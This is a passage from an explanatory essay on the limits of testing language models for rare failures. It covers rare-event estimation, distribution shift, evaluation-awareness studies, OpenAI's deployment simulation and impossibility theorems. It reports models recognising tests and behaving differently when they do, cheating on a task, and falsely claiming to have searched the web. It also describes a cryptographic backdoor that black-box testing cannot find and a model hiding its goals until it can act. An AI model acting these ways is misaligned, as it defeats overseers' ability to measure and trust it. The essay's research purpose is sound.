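This is because any of the n tests could equally well have come last. A test in that position would have revealed a new kind of failure only if no other test had shown the same kind, which is true of exactly f₁ of the n tests. If 12 kinds of failure have each appeared once in 20,000 tests, the chance that the next test reveals a new kind is about 0.06 percent. For a chatbot that answers 10 million requests a day, this would mean about 6,000 failures a day of kinds that the tests never found.

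Böhme checked the estimate by running a widely used fuzzer on six open-source programs for a total of 8.2 months. The estimate was reasonably accurate and improved as the runs got longer, even though the fuzzer chose new inputs based on what earlier ones had revealed, so its samples weren't independent.

The estimate can also be useful when no error has appeared. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that the first error would be something new, so its probability can't exceed the probability of seeing anything new. After n independent tests with no errors, though, the ordinary bound of 3/n may be tighter. For 20,000 tests, that bound is 0.015 percent, compared with an estimate of 0.06 percent if 12 kinds were each seen once.

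With a language model, the estimate depends on how the tester sorts failures into kinds. If every distinct wording counts as a kind, nearly all kinds will appear only once and the estimate will be close to 100 percent. If "bad advice" is a single kind, the estimate may be zero after two examples, even if many sorts of bad advice remain unseen. The tester also has to notice a new failure when it appears. The formula doesn't measure how serious that failure will be.

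### What the computer recognises

Estimating a rare rate usually takes thousands of verdicts, so the experimenters chose failures that a computer can recognise. Jones and colleagues looked for an exact sentence or a keyword, Parulekar and Liu for a single token, and Reichherzer and colleagues for code that failed an automatic check. These are proxies for the failures people care about, since a model can give the same dangerous instructions in other words, and a keyword can appear in a harmless answer.

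Several methods also need a score that rises gradually as outputs get closer to failure. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) studied how often a small story model writes text that is very hard to read. Because readability comes in degrees, they could steer sampling towards less and less readable text and estimate the frequency of far rarer cases than direct sampling reached with the same number of tokens. They warn that when almost every answer lacks a property, these methods need a substitute measure that varies more smoothly and tracks the property well.

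For advice about the brother's unpaid loan, only a model judge could practically recognise failures. Even a perfect method for estimating rare events would then mostly measure the judge's false alarms. Methods that steer towards high scores also steer towards replies that fool the judge, which makes this problem harder to notice.

Changing the definition of failure after sampling can also make an estimate inaccurate. After a run, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold so that milder stories also counted, which raised the true failure rate about sevenfold. They then re-estimated the rate from the same samples. Estimates from two methods that steer the model towards the original kind of failure were about 60 percent too low, because those methods had rarely produced the milder stories. Estimates from the best weighted ensembles were within about 2 percent of the true rate on average.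 Testers who expect to revise their definition therefore have good reason to use a weighted ensemble.

### Checking an estimate that nobody can count

Researchers can check a method for estimating rare failures only where they can count failures directly. Reichherzer and colleagues required at least five failures in the direct count for every target. At a rate of one in a billion, the 4.3 billion inputs behind Parulekar and Liu's reference values would produce only about four failures, so a reference value at that rate would have a relative error of about 48 percent.

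Jones and colleagues never forecast for a deployment more than 1,000 times the size of the test, and they acknowledge that deployments that small could have served as tests themselves. A chatbot's 3.65 billion requests in a year would be about four million times the size of a 900-prompt test. Jones and colleagues expect the same linear trend to continue, but they didn't test this, and a group of prompts too rare to appear among 90,000 could change the trend. They also drew the test and deployment prompts from the same distribution, so their results don't cover changes in how people use a model.

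The published errors are therefore good evidence about rates of around one in 100,000 for narrow, well-defined failures, mostly in small or old models. The only direct comparison here at one in a billion is for single tokens in models with at most four layers. A developer could still use these methods to tell which of two versions of a model is closer to failing, or to decide which prompts to investigate first. An error of a factor of ten would often be tolerable for those purposes, but not for a claim that a disaster will happen less than once a year.

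## What happens when real use differs from the test?

The upper bound of 3/n and the estimates for rarer failures apply only to the distribution from which the tester drew the inputs. If users send inputs from a different distribution, the model's failure rate can be tiny in testing and large in use, even if the tester measured the test failure rate perfectly.

### Three kinds of mismatch

Real use may involve inputs the testers did not sample. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow. An owner in a snowy region will drive through snow on nearly every trip. Similarly, testers might describe the brother's unpaid loan in three tidy sentences, while a real user pastes in forty messages from the family's group chat.

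Users also change what they ask once the system exists. Someone who gets good advice about the brother may next ask the model to write to him, and later let it handle the whole correspondence. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* lists new tools, new applications, world events and the seasons among the causes of such shifts. In OpenAI's data, the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more during one model's deployment than between that model and the next. OpenAI also adjusted the models' instructions over that time, so changing use may explain only part of this variation.

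Finally, the system itself may respond to signs of a test.

Classical reliability theory allowed for the first two problems. Ladkin and Littlewood's conditions rule out both, and engineers can update an operational profile when use changes. Researchers seldom considered software that reacts to being tested, because ordinary software rarely does. For example, a reactor's shutdown program computes its output from sensor readings, and a good simulator supplies the same readings as a real emergency. In the best-known exception, Volkswagen fraudulently programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run cleaner during it, as US regulators revealed in 2015.

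A language model can react to tests without anyone programming it to. Its input text contains most of what distinguishes a benchmark question from a real request, and it may have learned about AI tests in training. Matching the test distribution to real use would still solve the problem in principle, but the match has to be much closer. An engineer testing a reactor program can ignore details that make no difference to the program, whereas any detail that reveals the test could matter for a model that reacts to tests.

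Even a small mismatch between test inputs and real inputs can make the upper bound on a model's failure rate much higher in real use than in testing. The total variation distance τ between the test and real-use distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of inputs. The model's failure rates under the two distributions can differ by up to τ. After 3,000 passes without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate in testing is 0.1 percent. If τ is 2 percent, the upper bound for real use is 2.1 percent, and further tests from the same source can't bring it below 2 percent.

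### A trigger that tests rarely meet

Srivastava's main result is a lower limit on how wrong a tester's estimate can be. It compares two models. One is safe. The other behaves identically except on inputs that contain some trigger, such as snow for the car. The trigger appears with probability at most ε in testing and at least δ in use. When it appears, it changes the expected loss, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, by L. The tester runs m random tests, sees only the outputs, and estimates the average loss in real use, which Srivastava calls the deployment risk. For at least one of the two models, the expected error of this estimate is at least

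(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

The proof starts from the chance that all m tests miss the trigger, which is at least (1 − ε)^m. When they all miss it, the tester sees the same evidence from both models and has no basis for giving them different estimates. But the models' true risks differ by at least δL, so any single estimate will be off by at least δL/2 on average across the two. The formula has a 4 instead of a 2 because one step of the proof is looser than it needs to be.

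Suppose ε is 10⁻⁵, δ is 0.1, L is 1 and the tester runs m = 10,000 tests. Then (1 − ε)^m is about 0.905, and the expected error is at least 0.025 × 0.905, or about 0.0226, which is more than two percentage points of risk.

The tester has about a 90 percent chance of never encountering the trigger. In that case, an unsafe model that fails only on the trigger passes all 10,000 tests, and the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.03 percent on its failure rate. In use, the model fails on 10 percent of requests. The bound is still correct for the test distribution, where the model's failure rate is 0.001 percent.

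By the same arithmetic as the 3/n rule, the tester needs about 3/ε tests, or 300,000, to have a 95 percent chance of meeting the trigger at least once. From one failure in 300,000 tests, the tester would learn that the problem exists, but not that users will run into it ten thousand times as often as testers do. If the test distribution never contains the trigger, ε is zero and the bound stays at δL/4 however many tests the tester runs.

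### How far the result reaches

These are worst-case results, and Srivastava says that they do not imply that typical trained models contain such triggers. They also become much weaker when testers can choose their own queries instead of sampling at random. The lower limit is then

(εL/4)(1 − mε),

which in the same example is about 0.00000225, ten thousand times smaller than before. To prove it, Srivastava scatters the trigger over the inputs at random, so that every query has the same chance ε of hitting it, however cleverly the tester chooses. But a trigger scattered in this way is, on average, just as rare in real use, so there is little risk to miss. The proof doesn't rule out finding a common trigger by looking for it. Someone testing a car can go and find snow.

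Srivastava relies on cryptography to build a trigger that is common in use but that no practical search will find. The model misbehaves only when the two halves of an input match under a secret function. Whoever controls the deployment has a key for producing matching halves and can put them in every input, while a tester without the key has practically no chance of finding a matching pair.

The proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a key. Most cryptographers believe this, but nobody has proved it. The proof also assumes that the tester can't compute the secret function, since a tester who could would pick one half and calculate the other. The result is therefore a good reason not to rely on testing if someone may have planted a backdoor, but it is much weaker evidence about behavior that a model learns in ordinary training.

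Srivastava is more optimistic about testers who can look inside the model. A probe, a classifier that reads the model's internal state, could detect when the trigger is active. The tester would then correct the probe's count for errors, using the same formula that corrects a model judge's raw score. But this requires samples from real use and a probe with known error rates. A tester who has never seen the trigger active has no examples for measuring those rates.

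### Can models tell a test from real use?

If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, whatever makes an input look like real use triggers the behavior that the test misses. Almost by definition, this trigger is rare in testing and common in use. How much more common it is in use depends on how well the model can tell the two apart.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each model several questions about whether a transcript came from a test. The models rated a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random real one 76 to 89 percent of the time (guessing would give 50 percent). In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’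 safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

The exact scores depend on which transcripts and questions researchers use. All six models in one comparison rated transcripts from Claude models as more like real use than transcripts from GPT or Gemini models, so the mix of transcripts can change which model seems best at recognising tests. Questions that worked well for one model worked badly for others. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, but this assumes the models answer honestly.

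OpenAI found a much wider gap when it compared its own tests with its own traffic. GPT-5.2 classified 98.9 to 100 percent of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38 percent of real conversations. The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions. Some of the real conversations it misclassified came from users who were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with schoolwork.

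These figures can be used to estimate how misleading a test might be in a bad case. Suppose a model fails only on inputs it classifies as real use, and fails on 1 percent of those. It classifies at most 1.1 percent of test inputs as real use, so its failure rate in testing is at most 0.011 percent. It classifies about 94.6 percent of real inputs as real use, so its failure rate in use is about 0.95 percent, at least 86 times as high. This case is hypothetical, since GPT-5.2 was reading finished transcripts and answering a direct question. A model working on a task may not make this classification at all.

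Asking a model whether it was being tested is a better measure of its awareness than counting how often it mentions a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute on two Claude models. When asked after the interaction, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 percent of tests, compared with 12.5 percent for the earlier Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 raised the subject unprompted in only 2.3 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent for Opus 4.5. Counting only unprompted mentions would have made the newer model seem less aware.

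*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports a similar disconnect in six open-weight models. In every model, a simple probe could distinguish test prompts from real ones with moderate accuracy. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers to an honesty benchmark showed no sign that the model suspected a test. The strength of the internal signal on a prompt hardly predicted whether the model would mention being tested.

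### Does recognition change behaviour?

A model could recognise every test and still behave as it would in real use. Anthropic asks its Claude models to behave the same way whether or not they think they are being tested. Measuring whether they do this is harder than measuring recognition, because it requires evidence of how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

In some experiments, models behaved better when they had reason to think they were being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat, both with and without a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The sentence lowered Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

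An earlier experiment changed the model's internal state instead of the prompt. Anthropic suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were associated with fake or suspicious content, as the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. This is consistent with the model behaving better when it suspects a test, though suppressing a feature may have other effects too.

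Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a difference in the opposite direction when they studied how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable situations in real use, so the tests made them look less safe than they were. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was measuring.

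Hsu and Arnesen then varied what the models were told. Telling them only that they were being tested made no significant difference. Telling them the test's true objective raised the success rate substantially, and telling them a false one lowered it. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might continue past a warning that would otherwise stop it. This may also fit peralice's result, because the added sentence announced a benchmark and also said that it measured behaviour.

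Since the error can go either way, a tester can't fix it by assuming that every model behaves a little worse in use. Anthropic's November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the report published with the model, doesn't settle the direction either. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviewed transcripts of simulated situations, and a judge scored them. In 43 percent of them, the evidence connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice that the model made, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that the card hardly estimates how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much. A choice shaped by suspicion of a test might be safer, worse or just different.

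When a model recognises that it is being tested, the test can become useless even if nobody knows how this affects the model's behaviour. Willison (2025) quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic declined to report full results from a set of extreme scenarios, including blackmail. The model had often said that it was in a test, and Anthropic did not trust the results to represent how it would behave in a real situation like these. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment for a similar reason. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

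### Tests built from real conversations

The main remedy is to take test inputs from real use. OpenAI's deployment simulation gives a new model the opening of a real conversation and lets it write the next reply. This addresses all three mismatches to some extent, because real users sent the inputs, recent conversations reflect recent habits, and the openings contain few signs of a test.

The simulated conversations looked much more like real use to GPT-5.2 than ordinary tests did. OpenAI used three measures of awareness: whether the model could identify a test when asked, whether it reasoned that it was in an alignment test, and whether it reasoned about oversight. On each, the rate in simulation was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real conversations, but in the traditional alignment tests, GPT-5.2 reasoned about oversight more than 500 times as often as in real use.

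OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about having used a tool. The researchers fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, but made those for two earlier models in retrospect. Across all three models, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

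The simulation predicted the direction of change 84 percent of the time when the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. OpenAI also compared the simulation with a traditional test made of prompts that had caused trouble before. On the kinds of misbehaviour that both could predict, the traditional test did little better than chance, getting the direction right 54 percent of the time, while the simulation got it right 92 percent of the time.

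For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Many of the rates had hardly changed, which favours that assumption. Among the 11 that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer than the assumption for eight. This is a respectable result, because developers mostly need forecasts for rates that change, but 11 is a small sample.

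The simulation's largest error was a 21-fold underestimate. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 again on conversations from its own deployment. This removed any difference in what users asked, but the large errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. OpenAI suspects the main cause was the software it used to generate the replies, which it has since changed. Without the differences between environments, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what users asked therefore mattered less than how realistic the simulation was, at least between successive versions of one product a few months apart.

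Realism is harder to achieve for agents. An agent may read files, run programs and contact other services hundreds of times during a task, and letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead had another model simulate the tool responses. A judge model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and tried to pick the real one. When the simulator had no extra information, the judge chose the simulation 11.6 percent of the time. When the simulator could consult the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only copies of network services, this rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

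Developers can also build tests from specific incidents. OpenAI paused internal use of a model designed for long tasks after the model caused problems, and turned the failures into new tests. It reports that improving the model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour in production, which is encouraging evidence that the tests measured something real. But like any tests selected for failures, they can't show how often a model fails.

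### What old conversations leave out

Most outside evaluators can't run these tests because the conversations are private, and OpenAI acknowledges that the most informative evidence about a leading model is often available only to its developer. Outsiders can use the public WildChat dataset instead, though its conversations date from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts are accurate enough to tell common problems from rare ones, but OpenAI checked them only for its own chatbot.

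OpenAI's sample left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not agreed to the use of their data. It can therefore include someone who pastes in the brother's messages but not someone who attaches the loan agreement. The method also simulates only one reply, so it can't show how a user would react to the new model's advice or how the conversation would continue. In early trials, however, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

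A simulation of one million conversations will probably still miss a disastrous failure that occurs once in 10 million. The results also depend on the model judge, which often relied on the tested model's written reasoning to identify deceptive intent. If future models reason less openly, the judge's verdicts on the same conversations will be less reliable.

New abilities cause a different problem, because people don't bother asking for things the current model can't do. Suppose the next model is the first that can negotiate with the brother by phone. The old conversations may contain thousands of requests for advice about him, but hardly any requests to call him.

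## Do impossibility theorems show that open-ended models cannot be tested?

Even a very realistic test covers only some of the requests a model could receive. Several recent papers claim to prove that neither testing nor any other kind of checking can establish that an AI system is safe. The proofs mostly adapt results from the 1930s to the 1970s about ordinary programs. They often rule out less than the papers' titles suggest, so their assumptions matter.

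The simplest argument is Weyuker's point that any finite set of correct results also fits infinitely many faulty programs. Suppose a program is meant to square whole numbers and gets every number from 1 to 1,000 right. A faulty program that squares numbers up to 1,000 but returns 0 for anything larger would pass the same tests. A tester who sees only the outputs can't deduce that the program is correct without an assumption that rules out the faulty one.

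### When passing implies correctness

John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, worked out what such an assumption would have to provide. They considered a test criterion, a rule that determines which test sets are good enough, and gave two conditions:

- The criterion is reliable for a program if the program passes either all the test sets that satisfy it or none of them.
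- The criterion is valid for a program if, should the program be faulty, at least one test set that satisfies the criterion exposes this.

If both conditions hold, a single successful test set proves the program correct. Reliability implies that the program would also pass every other test set that satisfies the criterion, and validity guarantees that a faulty program would fail at least one of them. Bernot's uniformity hypothesis supports a similar inference for a single class of inputs.

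It is hard to know that the conditions hold. Suppose a program should square a number but doubles it instead, so it is right only for 0 and 2. The criterion "test 0 or 2" is reliable because the program always passes, but it isn't valid. "Test any one number" is valid because 3 would expose the fault, but it isn't reliable because 2 would not. "Test any number except 0 and 2" is both reliable and valid, but a tester would have to know about the fault to choose it.

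Zhu, Hall and May (1997), in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, mention a further problem that Weyuker and Thomas Ostrand noticed in 1980. For any given program, every criterion is valid, reliable or both. If a criterion isn't valid, the program is faulty but passes every test set that satisfies the criterion, which makes the criterion reliable. Showing that a criterion meets one of the two conditions therefore doesn't show that it is better than any other criterion.

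Howden (1976), in *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy*, called a test set reliable if it exposes a fault whenever the program has one. He proved that no procedure can construct such a set for every program, even though one always exists and never needs more than one input. If the program is faulty, one input on which it fails is enough, and if the program is correct, no test is needed.

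No procedure can find a reliable test set for every program, because such a procedure would solve the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. For any program M, we can write a second program that receives a number n, runs M for n steps, and prints 1 if M has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. This second program always finishes, and if its specification requires it always to print 0, it is correct exactly if M never stops. Running it on a reliable test set would therefore show whether M ever stops.

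Testers can avoid Howden's result by narrowing the class of programs. Tsun Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, considered only software whose control structure is a fixed list of states with rules for moving between them. If the tester also knows the maximum number of states, a finite test set can expose every fault in that structure. *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976) proves that a finite test set is enough whenever the program and a correct version both belong to a known finite set of candidates. For each wrong candidate, the tester can include one input on which it differs from the correct version.

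In principle, this applies to language models, because a network with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each is one of a finite number of possible networks, at most 2 to the power of 112 billion. But the guarantee is useless in practice, because the required test set could be far too large to run. The guarantee also requires a correct version to compare with, and nobody has one for advice about the brother's unpaid loan.

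### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice generalized Turing's result about whether programs stop. He proved that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether the program has it. A property is semantic if it depends only on the outputs a program gives for each input, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

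For example, suppose the property is "never prints a recipe for poison". For any program M, we can write a new program that runs M and, if M ever stops, prints the recipe. The new program is safe exactly when M never stops. An algorithm that recognised every safe program would therefore solve the halting problem. The same construction works for any other property of this kind.

The theorem applies to algorithms that read the program's code as well as to testing, but it doesn't apply to properties of the code itself. For example, we can check whether a network has fewer than 8 billion weights by counting them.

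### From every program to one model

A property can be undecidable for programs in general and still be provable for a particular program. For example, a one-line proof shows that a program that ignores its input and prints only "hello" never prints a recipe for poison. Programmers have also produced machine-checked proofs for much larger pieces of software, often by writing the code so that it is easier to prove correct. Rice's theorem isn't the reason nobody can do the same for everything a leading language model might say.

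A deployed model is also finite. Its weights are fixed, its numbers have limited precision, and it accepts a limited number of tokens. If its running time is limited too, undecidability is not an obstacle, because someone could in principle test every case. In practice, there are far too many possible prompts to try them all. An agent that can keep writing to outside files and run indefinitely may not have these limits, but its operator can restore them by capping its storage and running time.

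Most importantly, a tester can aim for a low failure rate instead of certainty. The 3/n bound from random tests holds however many possible inputs there are. Howden's and Rice's theorems don't conflict with it, because the bound allows for some failures and a small chance of being wrong. Such estimates do have limits. Butler and Finelli showed that some target failure rates are too low to confirm by testing, and Srivastava's bounds concern failures that are common in use but rare in tests.

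### Sound, complete and fast

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no procedure for certifying that an AI system is aligned can be sound, complete and tractable at once. An aligned system is one that behaves as required over its whole range of inputs. A sound procedure certifies only aligned systems, a complete one certifies all of them, and a tractable one has a running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

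One of Agarwal's two theorems is that a sound and complete procedure can't be tractable. For systems that can carry out any computation, this follows from Rice's theorem. Agarwal concedes that today's deployed language models are not such systems, because their input length and precision are limited. For them, the argument relies on a 2017 proof by Guy Katz and colleagues that verifying certain properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete. Most computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem. But NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so some networks may still be easy to verify.

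The other theorem is that a sound and tractable procedure can't be complete, because it can try only finitely many inputs. Agarwal illustrates this with systems that receive a number x between 0 and 1 and output 1 if x is above a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. A system counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95 percent of the range, so θ must be at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but a tester can distinguish them only by trying an x between those two values.

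This proof has a gap. Agarwal defines the verification procedure as taking the system itself as input, but the proof assumes the procedure can use only the system's answers. A verifier that could inspect the system would read θ, compare it with 0.05, and always be right. The theorem therefore applies to black-box testing, which observes only inputs and outputs, but not to verification in general.

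A black-box tester who knows where the limit is can test x = 0.05 and get the right verdict for every system except one whose threshold is exactly 0.05. Agarwal's formula for how many aligned systems a tester must reject assumes an adversary who sets the limit after seeing which inputs the tester chose. A tester who picks inputs at random doesn't need to know that the system has a threshold. About 1,500 random inputs are enough to tell an output share of 96 percent from one of 94 percent, with at most about a 5 percent chance of error.

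Agarwal also reports an experiment with a network of 32 hidden units that should output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region. A fast, sound method certified subregions covering up to 49 percent of the square, but failed on those covering 64 percent or more. An exact method could settle the question for a network this small, so the failure shows a weakness of the fast method rather than a limit on all methods.

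Agarwal anticipates most of the replies and accepts them as alternatives to a full certificate. Developers can run slow, exact checks on small components, certify behaviour over a limited range of inputs, or accept a small probability of certifying a misaligned system. Agarwal places all current evaluation of alignment in the last group and adds that nobody has a ground truth against which to calibrate that probability.

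Both theorems assume that somebody has defined alignment mathematically. Nobody has done this for family advice, so the oracle problem remains. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that a complete specification of harm is impossible whenever harm is defined outside the system's own specifications. If Young is right, even a perfect certificate would show only that the model meets an incomplete specification.

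### Systems that rewrite themselves

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies Rice's theorem to systems that can carry out any computation and can rewrite themselves without restriction. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that exhaustive search could certify any single, fixed, finite system, though the search may take too long to be practical. Chess, for example, is finite but has around 10⁴⁴ positions.

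Melo and colleagues argued in 2025 that restricting AI to machines that are guaranteed to halt makes alignment decidable. Gumbau Mezquita replies with Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that hold in every finite structure. It follows that no general procedure can certify a requirement across all possible finite machines. This is correct, but a company needs a certificate only for the model it releases.

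Gumbau Mezquita wants the wider guarantee because a system that rewrites itself might turn into any of those machines. The paper therefore applies Rice's theorem to a new property, whether a system's next change to itself preserves its safety status. No algorithm can decide this for every system if the rule for making changes makes some safe systems unsafe and meets a few technical conditions. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

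That conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose the safety requirement is to always print a number and never print 7, and each update adds 1 to whatever the program prints. This update meets the theorem's conditions, since it turns a program that prints 6 into one that prints 7. But a program that starts by printing 8 will print 9, then 10, and so on, so its behaviour never stops changing and it never prints 7. This is another question that is undecidable in general but easy to answer for a particular system.

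Another theorem in the paper concerns checks that examine a finite set of inputs at each stage. For any such check that passes a system whenever all the examined outputs are correct, Gumbau Mezquita constructs a system that passes at every stage but is always unsafe. This system behaves correctly on the inputs that the check will examine and wrongly on all others.

The construction works only because it uses the list of test inputs. If the tester draws fresh inputs at random from real use after the system is final, the system can't be built around them. If users often send inputs outside the old list, the new sample will probably reveal the failures; otherwise, the failure rate in use is low. For random samples of this kind, the theorem doesn't support Gumbau Mezquita's claim that the problem remains even under repeated statistical certification, for example at 99.9 percent confidence.

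The paper also argues that using one AI to supervise another leads to an endless regress, because a supervisor that can follow everything a general system does must be just as general and needs a supervisor of its own. But a supervisor doesn't always have to be as general as the system it checks. A proof checker, for example, is far simpler than the models whose proofs it verifies. Gumbau Mezquita discusses a scheme in which a system must attach a proof of safety to each action, and notes that this scheme would block safe actions whose proofs are too long.

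The warning about change is still useful, because a retrained model released before its new tests are finished runs unchecked in the meantime. The developer can avoid this by finishing the tests first. Gumbau Mezquita also accepts that no general theorem can determine whether a particular system will become unsafe.

### Honest until midnight

*AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (Arvan, 2025), an opinion article in Scientific American, uses the finite-evidence argument against the idea that testing can show which goal a model has learned. Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, compares a rule to tell humans the truth with a rule to tell them the truth until gaining power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then to lie.

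Everything a model did before that date was equally consistent with both rules. The date has passed, but the argument works equally well with a later one. For any rule that fits the test results and produces good behavior, infinitely many rules that produce bad behavior fit them too. Arvan concludes that researchers can't reliably establish that a model is aligned, whether they study its answers or its internal workings. He adds that a misaligned model with good strategic reasoning would hide its goals until it could act on them.

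The argument seems to prove too much, since it applies equally to people. A cashier who has been honest for twenty years has also followed the rule "be honest until the safe holds ten million dollars". Arvan says that police, armies and social pressure keep people in line, and that AI will need similar treatment. But all the evidence that police deter theft is equally consistent with the rule that they deter it only until some future date, so if finite evidence can't justify trust in a model, it can't justify trust in Arvan's remedy either.

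The missing step is to ask how plausible each rule was before the tests. For two rules H₁ and H₂ and test results D, Bayes' theorem gives

P(H₁|D) / P(H₂|D) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(D|H₁) / P(D|H₂)].

Arvan is right that if both rules predict the same results, the tests leave the odds unchanged, because the last factor is 1. But if the honest rule was a thousand times as plausible as the other before the tests, it still is afterwards. Infinitely many alternatives don't change this, because their probabilities can add up to a small total. If the first has a probability of 0.0005 and each later one is half as likely as the one before, they add up to 0.001.

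With ordinary software, a tester can often exclude strange rules by reading the code. A calculator whose code never consults a clock can't start giving wrong answers at midnight. A language model with fixed weights gets the date only from its input, so a tester can put a future date in the prompt and observe the output. Testing how a model would behave with real power over humanity is much harder, because a test could only simulate that power and the model might detect the simulation.

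*Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, compares the argument with reasoning about gravity. People expect gravity to work tomorrow because that is the simplest explanation of what they have seen. The writer who posed the question doubts that simplicity is as reliable a guide to language models, since training can have complex and unintended effects.

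That doubt is much more reasonable for some rules than for others. Training can favour "behave well when this looks like a test", because a model that follows it earns the same rewards as one that always behaves well, but nothing in training favours an exception at midnight on one particular date. Models can often recognise tests, and some have behaved differently when told about them. Arvan's argument is therefore a weak proof that testing is futile, but a good reason to look for evidence about the particular exceptions that training might produce.

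### Never wrong, trusted and as good as people

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that an AI system can't have three properties at once. Their definitions are very strict:

- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know".
- It is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
- It is an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

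The proof is a variation on Turing's. Let A be a system that always gives an answer when asked whether a program stops. We can write a program G that runs A on the question of whether G itself stops. G runs forever if A answers yes and stops immediately if A gives any other answer.

If A is safe, it can't answer yes, because answering yes would make the answer false. So A gives some other answer, and G stops. Anyone who assumes that A is safe can prove in this way that G stops, but A can't answer yes. A human can therefore solve a problem that A can't, so A is not an AGI under the definition. Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version of this result for systems that are random or may never answer.

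The human wins because of how G works, not by being cleverer. G asks A and ignores what the human says, so only A's answer can make itself false. A program that asked a particular person and did the opposite would put that person in A's position. Panigrahy and Sharan say that they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior in general.

They anticipate several replies. Training a new system to handle G doesn't help, because someone can write another program that calls the new system. Limiting the running time doesn't remove the problem either. With a limit of a billion steps, people who trust A can easily prove that a certain program won't stop in time, but A must answer "don't know" unless it runs for nearly a billion steps itself. They also relax the definition of safety so that A may give probabilities, provided these are within 0.25 of the true ones. Even then, A always abstains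 on some program that provably stops with a probability of at least 99 percent.

None of this limits testing. The definition of trust allows the assumption of safety to rest on proof, experiments or anything else. A system is unsafe if it makes even one false claim, and it is not an AGI if it leaves even one problem unsolved. So a model that answered every question correctly except the ones built to contradict it would fail these definitions but could still pass every test of practical interest. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that less strict definitions could be useful in practice and that their result doesn't rule them out.

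### Distinctions the evaluator can't see

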